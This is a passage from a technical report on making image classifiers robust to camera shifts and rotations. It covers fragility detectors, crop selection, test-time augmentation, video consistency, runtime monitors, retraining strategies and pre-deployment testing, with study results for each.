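| No detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,490 | 25% |
| Standard | 1,954 | 1,290 | 664 | 1,200 | 15% |
| Intermediate | 2,422 | 1,490 | 932 | 1,000 | 13% |
| Sensitive | 3,200 | 1,740 | 1,460 | 750 | 11% |

If each review takes ten seconds, reviewers need 5.4 hours per 10,000 images at the standard setting and 8.9 hours at the sensitive setting. Even then, about one in nine unreviewed images is fragile.

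Moving from the standard to the sensitive setting adds 1,246 reviews and finds 450 more fragile images, so it is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about 2.8 reviews. With all the options in the table available, the detector isn't worth using if a miss costs less than 1.5 reviews. The standard setting is cheapest up to 2.3, the intermediate one up to 3.1 and the sensitive one up to 9.1. Above that, it is cheaper to review every image. (This assumes that the reviewer is always right.)

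However, missing a fragile image often does no harm, because the network may still have labelled it correctly. The network got about 1,070 of the original images wrong. Even if all of those were fragile, it classified at least 1,420 of the 2,490 fragile images (57%) correctly. If 40% of the missed images are misclassified, the sensitive setting is better than the standard one only when preventing a wrong answer is worth more than about seven reviews.

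Reviewing a fragile image that already has the right label achieves nothing if the company will act only once, on that photograph. In that case, a score that predicts errors is more useful than one that predicts fragility. If the system will classify the same object again from slightly different angles, the fragility flag is useful because it indicates that the label may change.

The burden also depends on how common fragile images are. The standard setting flagged about 9% of the robust images. If only 200 of 10,000 images were fragile and the detector worked equally well, it would find about 104 of them and raise about 870 false alarms, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. Current networks flip less often under small shifts than these older ones, so a company whose camera hardly moves should expect a proportion of false alarms closer to this. A company that tests variants instead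 can save computation by skipping images whose margin is large enough for a no-flip certificate.

### Choosing the same crop every time

Some repairs avoid the alarm altogether. Shifman and Weiss propose a method called Robust Inference by Crop Selection, which works with any existing classifier and needs no retraining. For a 224-pixel image, it works as follows:

1. Consider every square crop 140 pixels wide. There are 85 possible positions in each direction, or 7,225 crops.
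2. Give each crop a score that depends only on its own pixels.
3. Discard crops at the edge of the range and any crop that doesn't score higher than its eight neighbours. Of the rest, choose the crop with the highest score.
4. Run the classifier on that crop alone.

Suppose the picture shows a bee and the camera moves by one pixel. Nearly all the crops in the old picture also exist in the new one, shifted by one pixel. If the highest-scoring crop is among them, the classifier receives the same pixels and gives the same answer. The crop doesn't need to be centred on the bee, as long as the method picks the same one both times.

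To demonstrate this, Shifman and Weiss used a score with no connection to the object. They multiplied the crop's pixels by a fixed set of random numbers, added up the results and took the remainder after division. They also tried a filter that detects blobs of a certain size, which is more likely to find the object. With DINOv2, the two scores gave almost the same accuracy (82.7% and 82.4%) and stability.

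The random score also allows a guarantee. Across the original picture and all its one-pixel shifts, there are 87 × 87 different crop positions, and 83 × 83 of them exist in every version. If the highest score is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it falls on a shared crop is

(83 / 87)² = 0.91

For shifts of up to Δ pixels, with n the width of the picture and k the width of the crop, the general formula is

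((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

At nine pixels, the guarantee falls to 42%. In practice the method does better, because a classifier often gives the same label to two different crops. The table compares each network before and after the repair with the random score, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy | Label kept under every 1-pixel shift | Label kept under every shift of up to 9 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
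| DINOv2 | 84.1 → 82.7 | 93.5 → 98.7 | 84.2 → 89.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 → 67.8 | 85.4 → 97.9 | 65.3 → 83.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 → 78.1 | 94.4 → 98.3 | 85.7 → 86.2 |

For DINOv2, the method looks worth the loss of accuracy if prediction changes under one-pixel shifts matter. Shifman and Weiss call that loss negligible for any classifier, but ConvNeXt-L lost more than five points and gained almost no robustness to shifts of up to nine pixels. The method is most valuable for image search, where DINOv2 kept the same closest match under every one-pixel shift for 95% of images, up from 62%.

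Larger crops lose less of the picture but leave fewer positions to choose from, which weakens the guarantee. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss of accuracy if the method takes a 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel image, as standard software already does. But with those sizes, the formula gives a guarantee of only 78% for one-pixel shifts.

The guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts. A rotation changes the pixels inside every crop, so a different crop may score highest. The method also makes wrong answers as steady as right ones, so a monitor that looks for flips can miss errors.

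### Averaging over variants

Test-time averaging picks the class with the highest average probability over several variants of the image. Voting on the labels is a simpler version that shows when the approach can work. Assuming errors on different variants are independent, if the model is right on 80% of an image's variants, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. If the model is right on only 40% and its errors are always the same wrong class, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting therefore tends to improve accuracy on images with a neighbour accuracy above 0.5 and reduce it on the most fragile ones, unless their wrong labels are spread over several classes.

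Averaging can also cause errors on images that the model would otherwise classify correctly. The April 2026 study *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* tested four models on three collections of medical images, averaging over 50 copies with random flips, rotations of up to 15°, crops, and changes of colour and sharpness. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases. The largest drop was for ResNet-18 on bowel tissue, from 87.0% to 55.4%. The only improvement was 1.6 points, for the same network on skin images.

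The test was harsh because the images were only 28 pixels wide, the networks had trained on unaltered pictures, and the average left out the original image. According to the abstract, adding more copies made the damage worse, but ResNet-18 lost as much as 43 points with a single altered copy and 31.6 with 50. The main problem was that the networks classified the altered copies poorly, and averaging only partly made up for it. Adding the original to a single altered copy cut ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 21.1 points to 2.6, though the benefit faded with ten or more copies.

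The study attributes the drop in performance mainly to batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values using averages recorded during training. Altered images have different averages. Recalculating the averages for the altered copies improved results on blood cells but worsened them on bowel tissue. Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because two simple models without it also lost about eight or nine points on blood cells.

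One way to avoid the harm is to learn how much weight to give each kind of variant. Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* for classifiers that return a list of possible classes, made long enough to include the true class with a chosen probability. They used some labelled images to find the weights that gave the best accuracy, and other images to set the length of the lists. On ImageNet, with the probability set to 99%, the learned weights cut the average list from 37.8 classes to 31.2, while a plain average over the same 12 kinds of variant cut it only to 35.6. The learned weights were consistently zero for blurring, reduced sharpness and shearing, so the company could skip those variants to save computation.

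### Turning the picture upright

Another repair is to estimate how the image has been rotated and rotate it back before classifying it. In *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to do this. It predicts the rotation, scale and other changes separately, within fixed limits, because an unconstrained network may learn to squash the image into a line.

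In the most striking result, a correction raised accuracy on rotated images from 52.95% to 96.10% without changing the classifier. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, not photographs, and accuracy on upright digits fell by about two points from 98.87%. The correction did worst on the digit 2, where it fixed 4,510 of 4,991 wrong answers but made 372 of 4,297 right answers wrong.

The starting point of 52.95% was low because the classifier hadn't learned to handle rotated digits. A test on photographs of European moths was fairer because it included a classifier trained on altered pictures. On rotated, resized and sheared photographs, an ordinary classifier scored 90.2%, the one trained on altered pictures scored 95.1%, and the best version of the correction method scored 96.5%. Training on altered pictures therefore gave most of the improvement without the correction method. On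 moths from Ecuador, the three scores were 61.7%, 70.7% and 72.8%.

Results on 12 medical datasets were mixed. On the breast ultrasound dataset, which had only 546 training images, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 84.7% or lower. Schmidt and colleagues point out that one side of an ultrasound image always corresponds to the source of the signal, so orientation carries information that a correction can destroy. They also found that the correcting network sometimes predicted nearly the same transformation for every image. Some of the gains on other medical datasets may therefore have little to do with correcting orientation.

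The network also estimates its uncertainty about the rotation, which tended to be higher for misclassified digits. This estimate might help flag images, but Schmidt and colleagues leave that test to future work. If the camera has a level sensor, it would be simpler to measure the roll and rotate the picture by that amount.

### Using successive video frames

Video supplies natural variants of an image, including changes of viewpoint, without extra runs of the model, since the system classifies each frame anyway. These frames reveal many failures. In tests by Shankar and colleagues, one network's accuracy fell by 13 to 17 points on the worst nearby frame, depending on whether the video ran at 25, 29 or 30 frames per second.

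In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) monitored models with short programs that raise an alarm when, for example, a car vanishes from one frame and reappears in the next. They checked 50 alarms from each program. For the two programs that tracked objects appearing and disappearing in street video, 96% and 88% of the alarms checked were real model errors. Some of the errors they found had confidence around the 94th percentile, so a confidence threshold would have missed them.

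Kang and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the programs missed. The programs would never flag a car that the model labels as a truck in every frame, for example. The checks also need a high enough frame rate, so the researchers couldn't use them on a driving dataset with only two frames per second.

A system can also use several video frames to correct a label. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a system that reads traffic signs from a moving vehicle. Existing models scored 20 to 30 points lower on video than on still images, on a combined measure of finding and labelling signs. The new system follows each sign and stores its last five labels. It locks the most common label once that label has appeared often enough with high enough confidence, and then changes it only after strong contrary evidence. This raised classification accuracy by 10.6 points over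 labelling each frame separately and took only 0.07 milliseconds per processed frame.

Mishra and colleagues also drove the system along a 26-kilometre route for 55 minutes. It kept up about 16 frames per second without overheating, which shows that the method can run on a small computer in a car. That result gives little information about how many signs the system misread on the road.

Keeping an old answer is risky because the scene itself may have changed. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, keeps an object for a short time after the detector loses it. In pilot tests, waiting five or eight frames before dropping an object lowered accuracy because the system kept reporting objects that were no longer there. Successive frames also tend to share the same blur or glare, so five frames provide less evidence than five independent views.

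### Watching for drift

A monitor can be useful even if nobody acts on individual alarms. If the share of flagged images rises, the camera, the scene or the mix of objects has probably changed. Suppose a factory checks 1,000 photographs a day and normally flags 20% of them. If the photographs were independent, the daily share would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so a share of 24% or more would be worth investigating. Photographs from the same day usually resemble each other, which makes the real variation larger, so the factory should first record the normal range over several weeks, and do so again after each model update.

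Flips may reveal some changes that average confidence does not, such as the noise that made networks overconfident in the tests by Kalita and Singh. But neither measure is likely to detect a rise in stable errors. If a hospital sees more patients with drusen, and the model confidently gives their scans the same wrong label when the view changes, the share of flagged scans may hardly change.

Other signals are therefore worth tracking too. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues propose a service for hospitals that tracks the quality of incoming scans, the distribution of the model's answers and how often radiologists agree with them. A rise in disagreement could reveal stable errors that the other two signals miss. They conclude that the service is feasible, but they tested it in a simulation, so we don't know how early it would catch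 a real problem.

### Monitors for aircraft and hospitals

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested monitors for a network that helps an aircraft land by camera. The network made errors on about 20% of 2,212 ordinary test images. Combining a monitor for conditions outside the system's intended use with one for unusual images reduced the remaining errors to 12.7%. The combination had an "availability cost" of 0.275, which seems to mean that out of every 100 images, the monitors also rejected about 27 that the network handled well. If so, they rejected nearly four good answers for each error they caught.

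The monitor for unusual images was good at rejecting foggy and noisy pictures, including many that the network could classify correctly. Another type of monitor, based on the network's internal calculations, was less effective at catching errors on damaged images because the damage affected the monitor too. DeepRobust-W might have the same weakness, since it uses the features of the network it is meant to check.

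*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for commercial software that hospitals use to detect bleeding in the brain. Several separate models also read each case, so the hospital doesn't need access to the product's internals. The monitor sorts cases by how far the radiologist can trust the software's answer and suggests a different action for each group. Fang and colleagues tested it on 2,919 studies and report that it improved overall performance.

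Everyday practice is much less advanced. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants weren't monitoring their AI, often because their projects were still at an early stage. Among the others, a fairly common method was to compare the software's results with radiologists' reports afterwards. This is slow, but unlike a check for flips, it can find wrong predictions that never change.

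A company with an automatic monitor can apply the same idea by checking a random sample of the images the monitor did not flag. With DeepRobust-W at its standard setting, about 30 of every 200 unflagged images would be fragile. The company could measure the neighbour accuracy of the sampled images and look at their labels to estimate how many fragile images the monitor misses and how many of the unflagged answers are wrong.

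## Does retraining on fragile images make a model more robust?

Training on rotated and shifted copies makes a model much more robust to rotation and shift. It is much less clear that a company should concentrate on the fragile images. The closest thing to a fair test compared concentrating on difficult images with treating all images alike. Concentrating on difficult images worked better for traffic signs but worse for CIFAR-10.

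### What the training minimises

Training adjusts a network's settings step by step to reduce a number called the loss. For one image, the loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true label. In the earlier bird example, a rotation lowered the probability of "bird" from 0.67 to 0.35, which raised the loss from about 0.4 to about 1.0.

Variants can enter the loss in several ways. Here L is the loss on one picture, x is an original, v is a random variant, and the total is averaged over all training images:

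| Method | Loss for each image |
| --- | --- |
| Random augmentation | L(v) |
| Worst-of-k training | the largest of L(v₁), L(v₂), …, L(vₖ) |
| Selective training | the largest of L(v₁), …, L(vₖ) if the image is on a list, such as a list of fragile images, and L(x) if it isn't |

Random augmentation adds hardly any computation. Worst-of-ten training takes about six times as long as ordinary training because the network has to process ten variants to find the one it will learn from.

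### Random and worst-of-ten training

Engstrom and colleagues compared the first two methods, using rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10%. Worst-case accuracy comes from their grid of 775 variants, and all figures are percentages:

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, worst case | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.6 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
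| Random augmentation | 90.0 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 32.9 |
| Worst of ten | 91.3 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 52.8 |
| Worst of ten, with voting | 93.4 | 77.3 | 74.9 | 56.5 |

Worst-of-ten training raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unaltered photographs. But the network still misclassified nearly half of the photographs at some angle and position.

The last row also includes voting over several random variants of each picture when the model runs. Voting works best once the network has learned to handle rotated pictures. With the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 92.6% to 80.4%.

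Random augmentation also created new failures on ImageNet. Accuracy under a random rotation and shift rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, but worst-case accuracy under shifts alone fell from 60.4% to 45.7%. So at least 14.7% of the photographs went from passing every tested shift to failing at least one, possibly because the random rotations and shifts replaced the random crops used in ordinary training. A network trained without those crops scored almost the same, 45.2%. A company that adds rotations should therefore keep its existing crops.

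Training on a wider range of variants doesn't always help. When Engstrom and colleagues trained with rotations of up to 40° and larger shifts, worst-of-ten accuracy on the original grid rose by two points on CIFAR-10 but fell by 2.5 points on ImageNet. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that augmentation helps most reliably when many of the altered copies stay close to the original. That would favour including many small rotations, but they tested image corruptions, pixel attacks and changes of domain, not rotation.

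### Penalising disagreement

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, add a penalty for giving different outputs on an image and its variant:

total loss = L + λD

L can be the loss on the original or on the variant, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the version that usually worked best, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the network gives a class the probability p on the original and q on the variant, D is the sum of q ln(q/p) over all classes. It is zero when the two outputs are identical, and about 0.21 for the rotated bird. Training still needs the ordinary loss, because a network that gave the same wrong output for the original and every variant would have no penalty.

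They used the same ranges as Engstrom and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with a ResNet-32 network:

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| Random augmentation | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| One random variant, with penalty | 89.3 | 73.5 | 96.2 | 90.7 |
| Worst of ten | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
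| Worst of ten, with penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |

The third row is probably the most useful for a company with a limited budget. A penalty on one random variant of every image did slightly better than worst-of-ten training and took much less computation. Using 20 variants instead of 10 added little accuracy and took much longer.

Yang and colleagues chose λ using worst-case accuracy on the test images, which makes the gains from the penalty look somewhat larger than they would be on new images. They found that a wide range of λ values beat training without a penalty, so choosing λ this way is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

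They also prove that a model can become robust to spatial variation without losing accuracy on unaltered pictures, assuming unlimited data, a flexible enough network and variants that always keep their correct label. In practice, worst-of-ten training with the penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures by 1.7 points, though it raised it slightly on SVHN.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a penalty based on which parts of a photograph support the network's answer. The method divides the photograph into 16 regions and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the region that best supports the label, until the chosen regions alone give that label a score of 0.7. It then rotates, flips or otherwise alters the photograph. The penalty grows if the network would now rank other regions above those that correspond to the ones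 chosen earlier.

The chosen regions became much more stable on one transformer, where a measure of their overlap before and after mirroring rose from 0.14 to 0.27. Accuracy on altered ImageNet photographs changed much less, as tests on two other networks showed:

| Network | Training | Unaltered | Crop | Rotation | Affine warp | Scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Before | 80.3 | 72.6 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
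| ResNet-50 | With penalty | 80.2 | 72.6 | 68.3 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Before | 83.8 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 78.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | With penalty | 83.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 80.8 | 79.7 |

The average gain on altered photographs was 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, though ConvNeXt-B got slightly worse under rotation. Each pass through the training set took about twice as long for a transformer. Spending the same time on ordinary training with rotated copies might work as well, but Jiao and colleagues didn't make that comparison for these two networks.

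Their method does nearly the opposite of concentrating on fragile images. It applies the penalty only when the network labels the original image correctly, with high confidence, and based on a small part of the image, because the chosen regions are otherwise unreliable guides.

### Searching for hard variants

Ten random variants may all miss the angle at which a network fails. Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool called SENSEI that searches for harder ones. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines the best solutions found so far:

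1. For each training image, SENSEI starts with a set of random variants, each defined by an angle, a shift and a shear (a sideways slant).
2. In each pass through the training set, it makes about ten new variants by changing one of these values or by combining two variants. For example, it might take the angle from one and the shift from another.
3. It runs the network on the new variants and trains on the one with the highest loss.
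4. It keeps the variants with the highest losses as the starting point for the next pass.

Worst-case accuracy, averaged over 15 networks on five datasets, was 4.8% after ordinary training, 65.8% with random augmentation, 75.3% with worst-of-ten training and 79.9% with SENSEI. Worst-of-ten training and SENSEI took about the same time on most datasets. *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, an industrial case study of user-interface images, also found that a genetic search made a classifier more robust than two random methods did. The developers in that study wanted augmentation that wouldn't slow down training.

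A second version of SENSEI skips the search for images that already seem robust, while still training on them. Gao and colleagues tried two rules for deciding which images to skip. Skipping by loss requires the loss to be at most 0.001, which means giving the true label a probability of at least 99.9%. Skipping by label only requires the network to label the image and its tested variants correctly. The table gives worst-case accuracy in percent, with training time in minutes where they report it:

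| Dataset | Worst of ten | SENSEI, all images | SENSEI, skipping by loss | SENSEI, skipping by label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic signs | 84.0 (18) | 88.2 (19) | 86.1 (12) | 79.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 75.1 (28) | 79.7 (29) | 78.6 (21) | 64.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.8 (192) | 70.7 (158) | 69.4 (120) | 49.4 |
| Faces | 76.9 (946) | 81.8 (962) | 81.1 (952) | 63.0 |
| SVHN | 75.7 (59) | 80.2 (59) | 79.7 (52) | 63.4 |

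Training that skipped images based on their loss scored between half a point and two points lower than training that searched on every image. It took about a quarter less time on average than worst-of-ten training, but no less time on faces, where few images were easy enough to skip.

Skipping by label, the rule most like selecting images by neighbour accuracy, did far worse. An image can pass all ten variants and still have a small margin, or fail at an angle that none of the ten covered, so the network can still learn from it. A company that trains hard only on images below a neighbour accuracy cutoff could therefore lose much of the benefit.

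### Retraining a finished model

A company that discovers fragile images usually already has a trained model. Gao and colleagues imitated this situation by first training networks in the ordinary way. They then generated as many variants as SENSEI would have used, added the worst variant of each image to the training set and trained for five more passes. Worst-case accuracy reached 78.3% on traffic signs and 43.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.2% and 70.7% for SENSEI.

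On CIFAR-10, retraining did even worse than using random augmentation from the start, which averaged 57.4% over the same four networks. The retraining lasted only five passes, and the added variants stayed the same while the network changed. Longer retraining with fresh variants might do better, but these results favour including variants throughout training over adding them afterwards.

### Selected images or all images?

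Skipping easy images saves time, but so does testing fewer variants of every image. Gao and colleagues varied both for one network on each of three datasets, and their figures allow a rough comparison at about half the full training time. Full training here means testing ten variants of every image:

| Dataset | Method | Share of full training time | Change in worst-case accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
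| Traffic signs | Five variants of every image | 54% | −2.6 |
| Traffic signs | Skip easy images | 56% | 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Five variants of every image | 47% | −1.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Skip easy images | 49% | −1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Five variants of every image | 46% | −2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Skip easy images | 55% | −7.7 |

Concentrating on difficult images was clearly better for traffic signs, slightly better for Fashion-MNIST and much worse for CIFAR-10. Many traffic signs are probably so easy to classify that training can safely skip them. Saving the same time on CIFAR-10 requires a looser threshold, which also skips images that still need training. The comparison is rough because the results for the two methods come from separate runs, whose full-training accuracies differed by up to three points. It also assumes that the skipping runs tested ten variants, as the main experiments did.

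Kuchnik and Smith (2018), in *Efficient Augmentation via Data Subsampling*, compared selections of equal size. They added shifted copies of some training images and tested on shifted pictures as well. They chose the images at random, by their loss, or by their influence, an estimate of how much the loss on an image would change if it were left out of training. These are the accuracies with the best selection rule:

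| Dataset | No shifted copies | Random 10% of images | Selected 10% of images | All images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 93.2 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 97.3 |
| NORB (toy objects) | 87.3 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 89.7 |

Using a well-chosen ten percent of the images worked about as well as using all of them. But Kuchnik and Smith picked the best selection rule after seeing the results, used tasks with only two classes, and trained a simple classifier on fixed features. They measured average accuracy, so the results don't show whether selection protects against the worst shift. Selecting images by how close they were to the class boundary generally worked less well than selecting them by loss or influence. Many fragile images probably lie near a boundary, so selecting by fragility may also work less well.

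The best evidence for selecting images by local stability is from October 2026, but it concerns pixel attacks. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, make one altered copy of each image by mirroring, shifting, reshaping or partly erasing it, and calculate

score = distance between the two sets of logits / distance between the two pictures

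If the logits move by 1.0 and the pixels by 5.0, the score is 0.2. In each batch of training images, the method attacks the 20% with the highest scores, then trains on the attacked versions and the unaltered rest. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under pixel attack was 38.5%, compared with 32.0% when the 20% were chosen at random, 31.9% when they were the images with the smallest margins, and 36.1% when the method attacked every image.

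This is direct evidence that a stability score can select better training images than chance or margin. However, the networks may not have trained for long enough, since the ordinarily trained one classified only 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, about nine points below the one Engstrom and colleagues used. With longer training, attacking every image might work better. The time on CIFAR-10 also fell only modestly, from 18.7 minutes to 16.1.

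The result applies to rotation only by analogy. Engstrom and colleagues showed that training against pixel attacks does little to protect against rotation, so the trained networks wouldn't help. The score might help, because it already uses mostly spatial variations. Replacing the pixel attacks with worst-of-ten rotations would be a simple experiment.

For rotation and shift, nobody seems to have selected images by neighbour accuracy, trained the whole network and compared the result with using the same amount of computation on every image. A fair test would count the time taken to find the fragile images. Measuring 50 variants of each image once is feasible, since it takes as many runs as five passes of worst-of-ten training. But the list of fragile images would go out of date as the network learned, so the company would have to repeat the measurement or use a rule that updates itself, as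 SENSEI does. Until someone does this test, it is safer to use variants of every image, with a penalty on disagreement, and to treat selection as a way to save time.

### Fragile images with bad labels

Some images look fragile only because their label is wrong. If a photograph of a truck is labelled "car", a network that always answers "truck" gets a neighbour accuracy of 0. Suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 training images have wrong labels, and that all 1,000 are among the 10,000 fragile images. Wrong labels then make up 10% of the fragile images but only 2% of the whole set, so training harder on the fragile images teaches the network more of the wrong labels.

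Worst-of-k training can do the same with variants. *Re-labeling ImageNet* estimated that 8% of routine random crops miss the labelled object. If every photograph had the same risk, there would be a 57% chance that at least one of ten random crops missed the object, and that crop would often have the highest loss. Small shifts and rotations rarely remove the object, so the risk is greatest with aggressive crops.

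A person should therefore check the labels of the images with the lowest neighbour accuracy before anyone trains on them. Some images will be ambiguous rather than mislabelled, and it may be better to accept more than one label for those.

### Classes that lose accuracy

*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* found that random crops harm some ImageNet classes, but part of the harm comes from the labels. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, studied the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most. Average accuracy on these classes fell by 5 points with the original labels, but by only 1 point when any reasonable label for the picture counted as correct. For "barn spider", accuracy fell from 63% to 47% with the original labels, but with the broader labels it was highest under the strongest cropping.

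Other accuracy losses were real. A tight crop of a car may show little except a wheel, and a network trained to call that crop "car" then gives the same answer for photographs of wheels. An earlier attempt to fix such problems failed because it turned off cropping for the classes that lost accuracy, while the misleading crops came from other classes. Kirichenko and colleagues instead changed the cropping of classes like "car", which the network was wrongly predicting more often, and accuracy on the affected classes improved by 2.5%.

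The harm can be larger on small images, where a crop removes more of the detail. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) found that stronger cropping raised average accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 up to a point. Beyond that, accuracy in some classes fell sharply enough to lower the average. Developers should check for classes the network now predicts too often, as well as those whose accuracy has fallen.

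### Keeping the test images separate

Training a model on the fragile images from a test set will probably improve its results on those images, but that doesn't show it will do better on new ones. Training only on rotated copies has the same problem, because the network still learns from the same objects and backgrounds.

The company can select fragile images from its training set, because Zhong and colleagues found almost as many in the CIFAR-10 training set as in the test set. It should use a separate set of images to choose the penalty strength or the selection cutoff, and keep the test images for a final comparison. That comparison should cover all the test images, because images that were robust before retraining can start to fail.

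### Changing the architecture

Another remedy is to redesign the network to reduce aliasing, which looks more promising for shifts than training on hard variants. On ImageNet, worst-of-ten training raised worst-case accuracy from 45.0% to 61.1% under rotations alone, but only from 60.4% to 61.2% under shifts alone. In Shifman and Weiss's tests, the anti-aliased network AFC kept its label under realistic shifts much more often than ResNet-50 did. However, the two studies used different measures, and AFC may differ from ResNet-50 in other ways. A fairer comparison would train both designs with and without augmentation, as *Generalization to translation shifts* (2022) does.

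Michaeli and Soudry's alias-free transformer added about as much training time as worst-of-ten training did. It also needs extra calculations for every prediction, whereas worst-of-ten training doesn't slow the finished network.

Reducing aliasing doesn't teach a network what a tilted object looks like. Some designs handle rotation directly, for example by applying each filter at four angles 90° apart. Yang and colleagues tested one such design on CIFAR-10. Its worst-case accuracy was 16.9% without rotated training pictures and 71.6% with them, slightly below the 73.5% for an ordinary network trained with the penalty on random variants. *Squared ℓ₂ Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) also found that augmentation could beat three designs built for rotation. The augmented networks did so even though they trained only on clockwise turns of up to 60° and the test included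 angles outside that range.

A company whose camera mainly shifts by a few pixels should therefore consider an anti-aliased network, and one whose camera tilts should start with rotated training pictures. A company could also combine the two, since an anti-aliased network can still train on rotated pictures.

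## What should be tested before a vision model is deployed?

Before releasing a vision model, a company should test it under the camera movements it expects, measure every image in a representative sample, and look at the worst results as well as the average. None of the published tests of real applications described below did all of this, and European rules don't yet require it.

### Skin lesions

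Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, built classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The classifiers did as well as dermatologists or better on the usual measures. The researchers then rotated and mirrored the photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. At least one of these changes altered the answer for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the collection of photographs, even though the training had already included rotated, brightened and darkened copies.

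One collection consisted of photographs that a veterans' hospital had sent to dermatologists for remote diagnosis. Results on held-out photographs had suggested an accuracy of 90.7%, but the classifier was right on only 77.2% of this collection. The alterations changed its answer for 16 of the 101 lesions.

Across three collections, the median change in the classifier's predicted probability of melanoma was only 1.4 percentage points. But the classifier reported melanoma whenever that probability exceeded 20.9%, a threshold chosen to catch as many melanomas as dermatologists do, so a change of that size can push a lesion at 20% over the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, different lesions would be close enough to switch classification, so a test should use the threshold that the clinic will use.

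For 79 of the lesions, the hospital had several photographs from the same visit, for example from different angles. The classifier gave conflicting answers for 24 of these lesions (30%), about twice the share that changed under the software alterations. The comparison is rough, because the 79 lesions are only part of the collection and real photographs can also differ in magnification, lighting and focus. But it suggests that testing a classifier on software-altered photographs can make it look more consistent than it will be in a clinic.

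### Tests without spatial variation

A "robustness" test may not include rotation or shift, so a company should check. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, published in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested two networks on images of bowel tissue in nine classes. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 90.7% on unaltered images to 40.2% under motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on unaltered images but hardly better under motion blur, at 40.7%. The other alterations changed the focus, staining, colour, brightness or pixel size, and none rotated or shifted the image. Rotation would have been an obvious addition, because a tissue sample can lie at any angle on a microscope slide.

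*Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three models that locate screws for a robot at the Danish Technological Institute. A mistake could make the robot damage a laptop. The institute had been adding flipped, blurred and brightened pictures to the training data, but it had no systematic test of robustness.

Isaku and colleagues added small, soft-edged patches of colour near the screws and used a genetic search to find faint patches that caused errors. Failure rates were 10.4% to 26.3% with the search, depending on the model, compared with 1.5% to 9.9% with random patches. These rates show how easily a search can find failures, not how often the robot would make mistakes. The position of the patches varied, but the camera and the laptop stayed where they were.

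### The expected camera movements

A test procedure should start with how the camera and the objects will move in use. For example, a factory might want a classifier to find cracked tiles on a conveyor belt. Measurements over a few weeks might show that tiles in the images are within 2° of straight, lie within 10 pixels of the centre, and vary in size by 5%.

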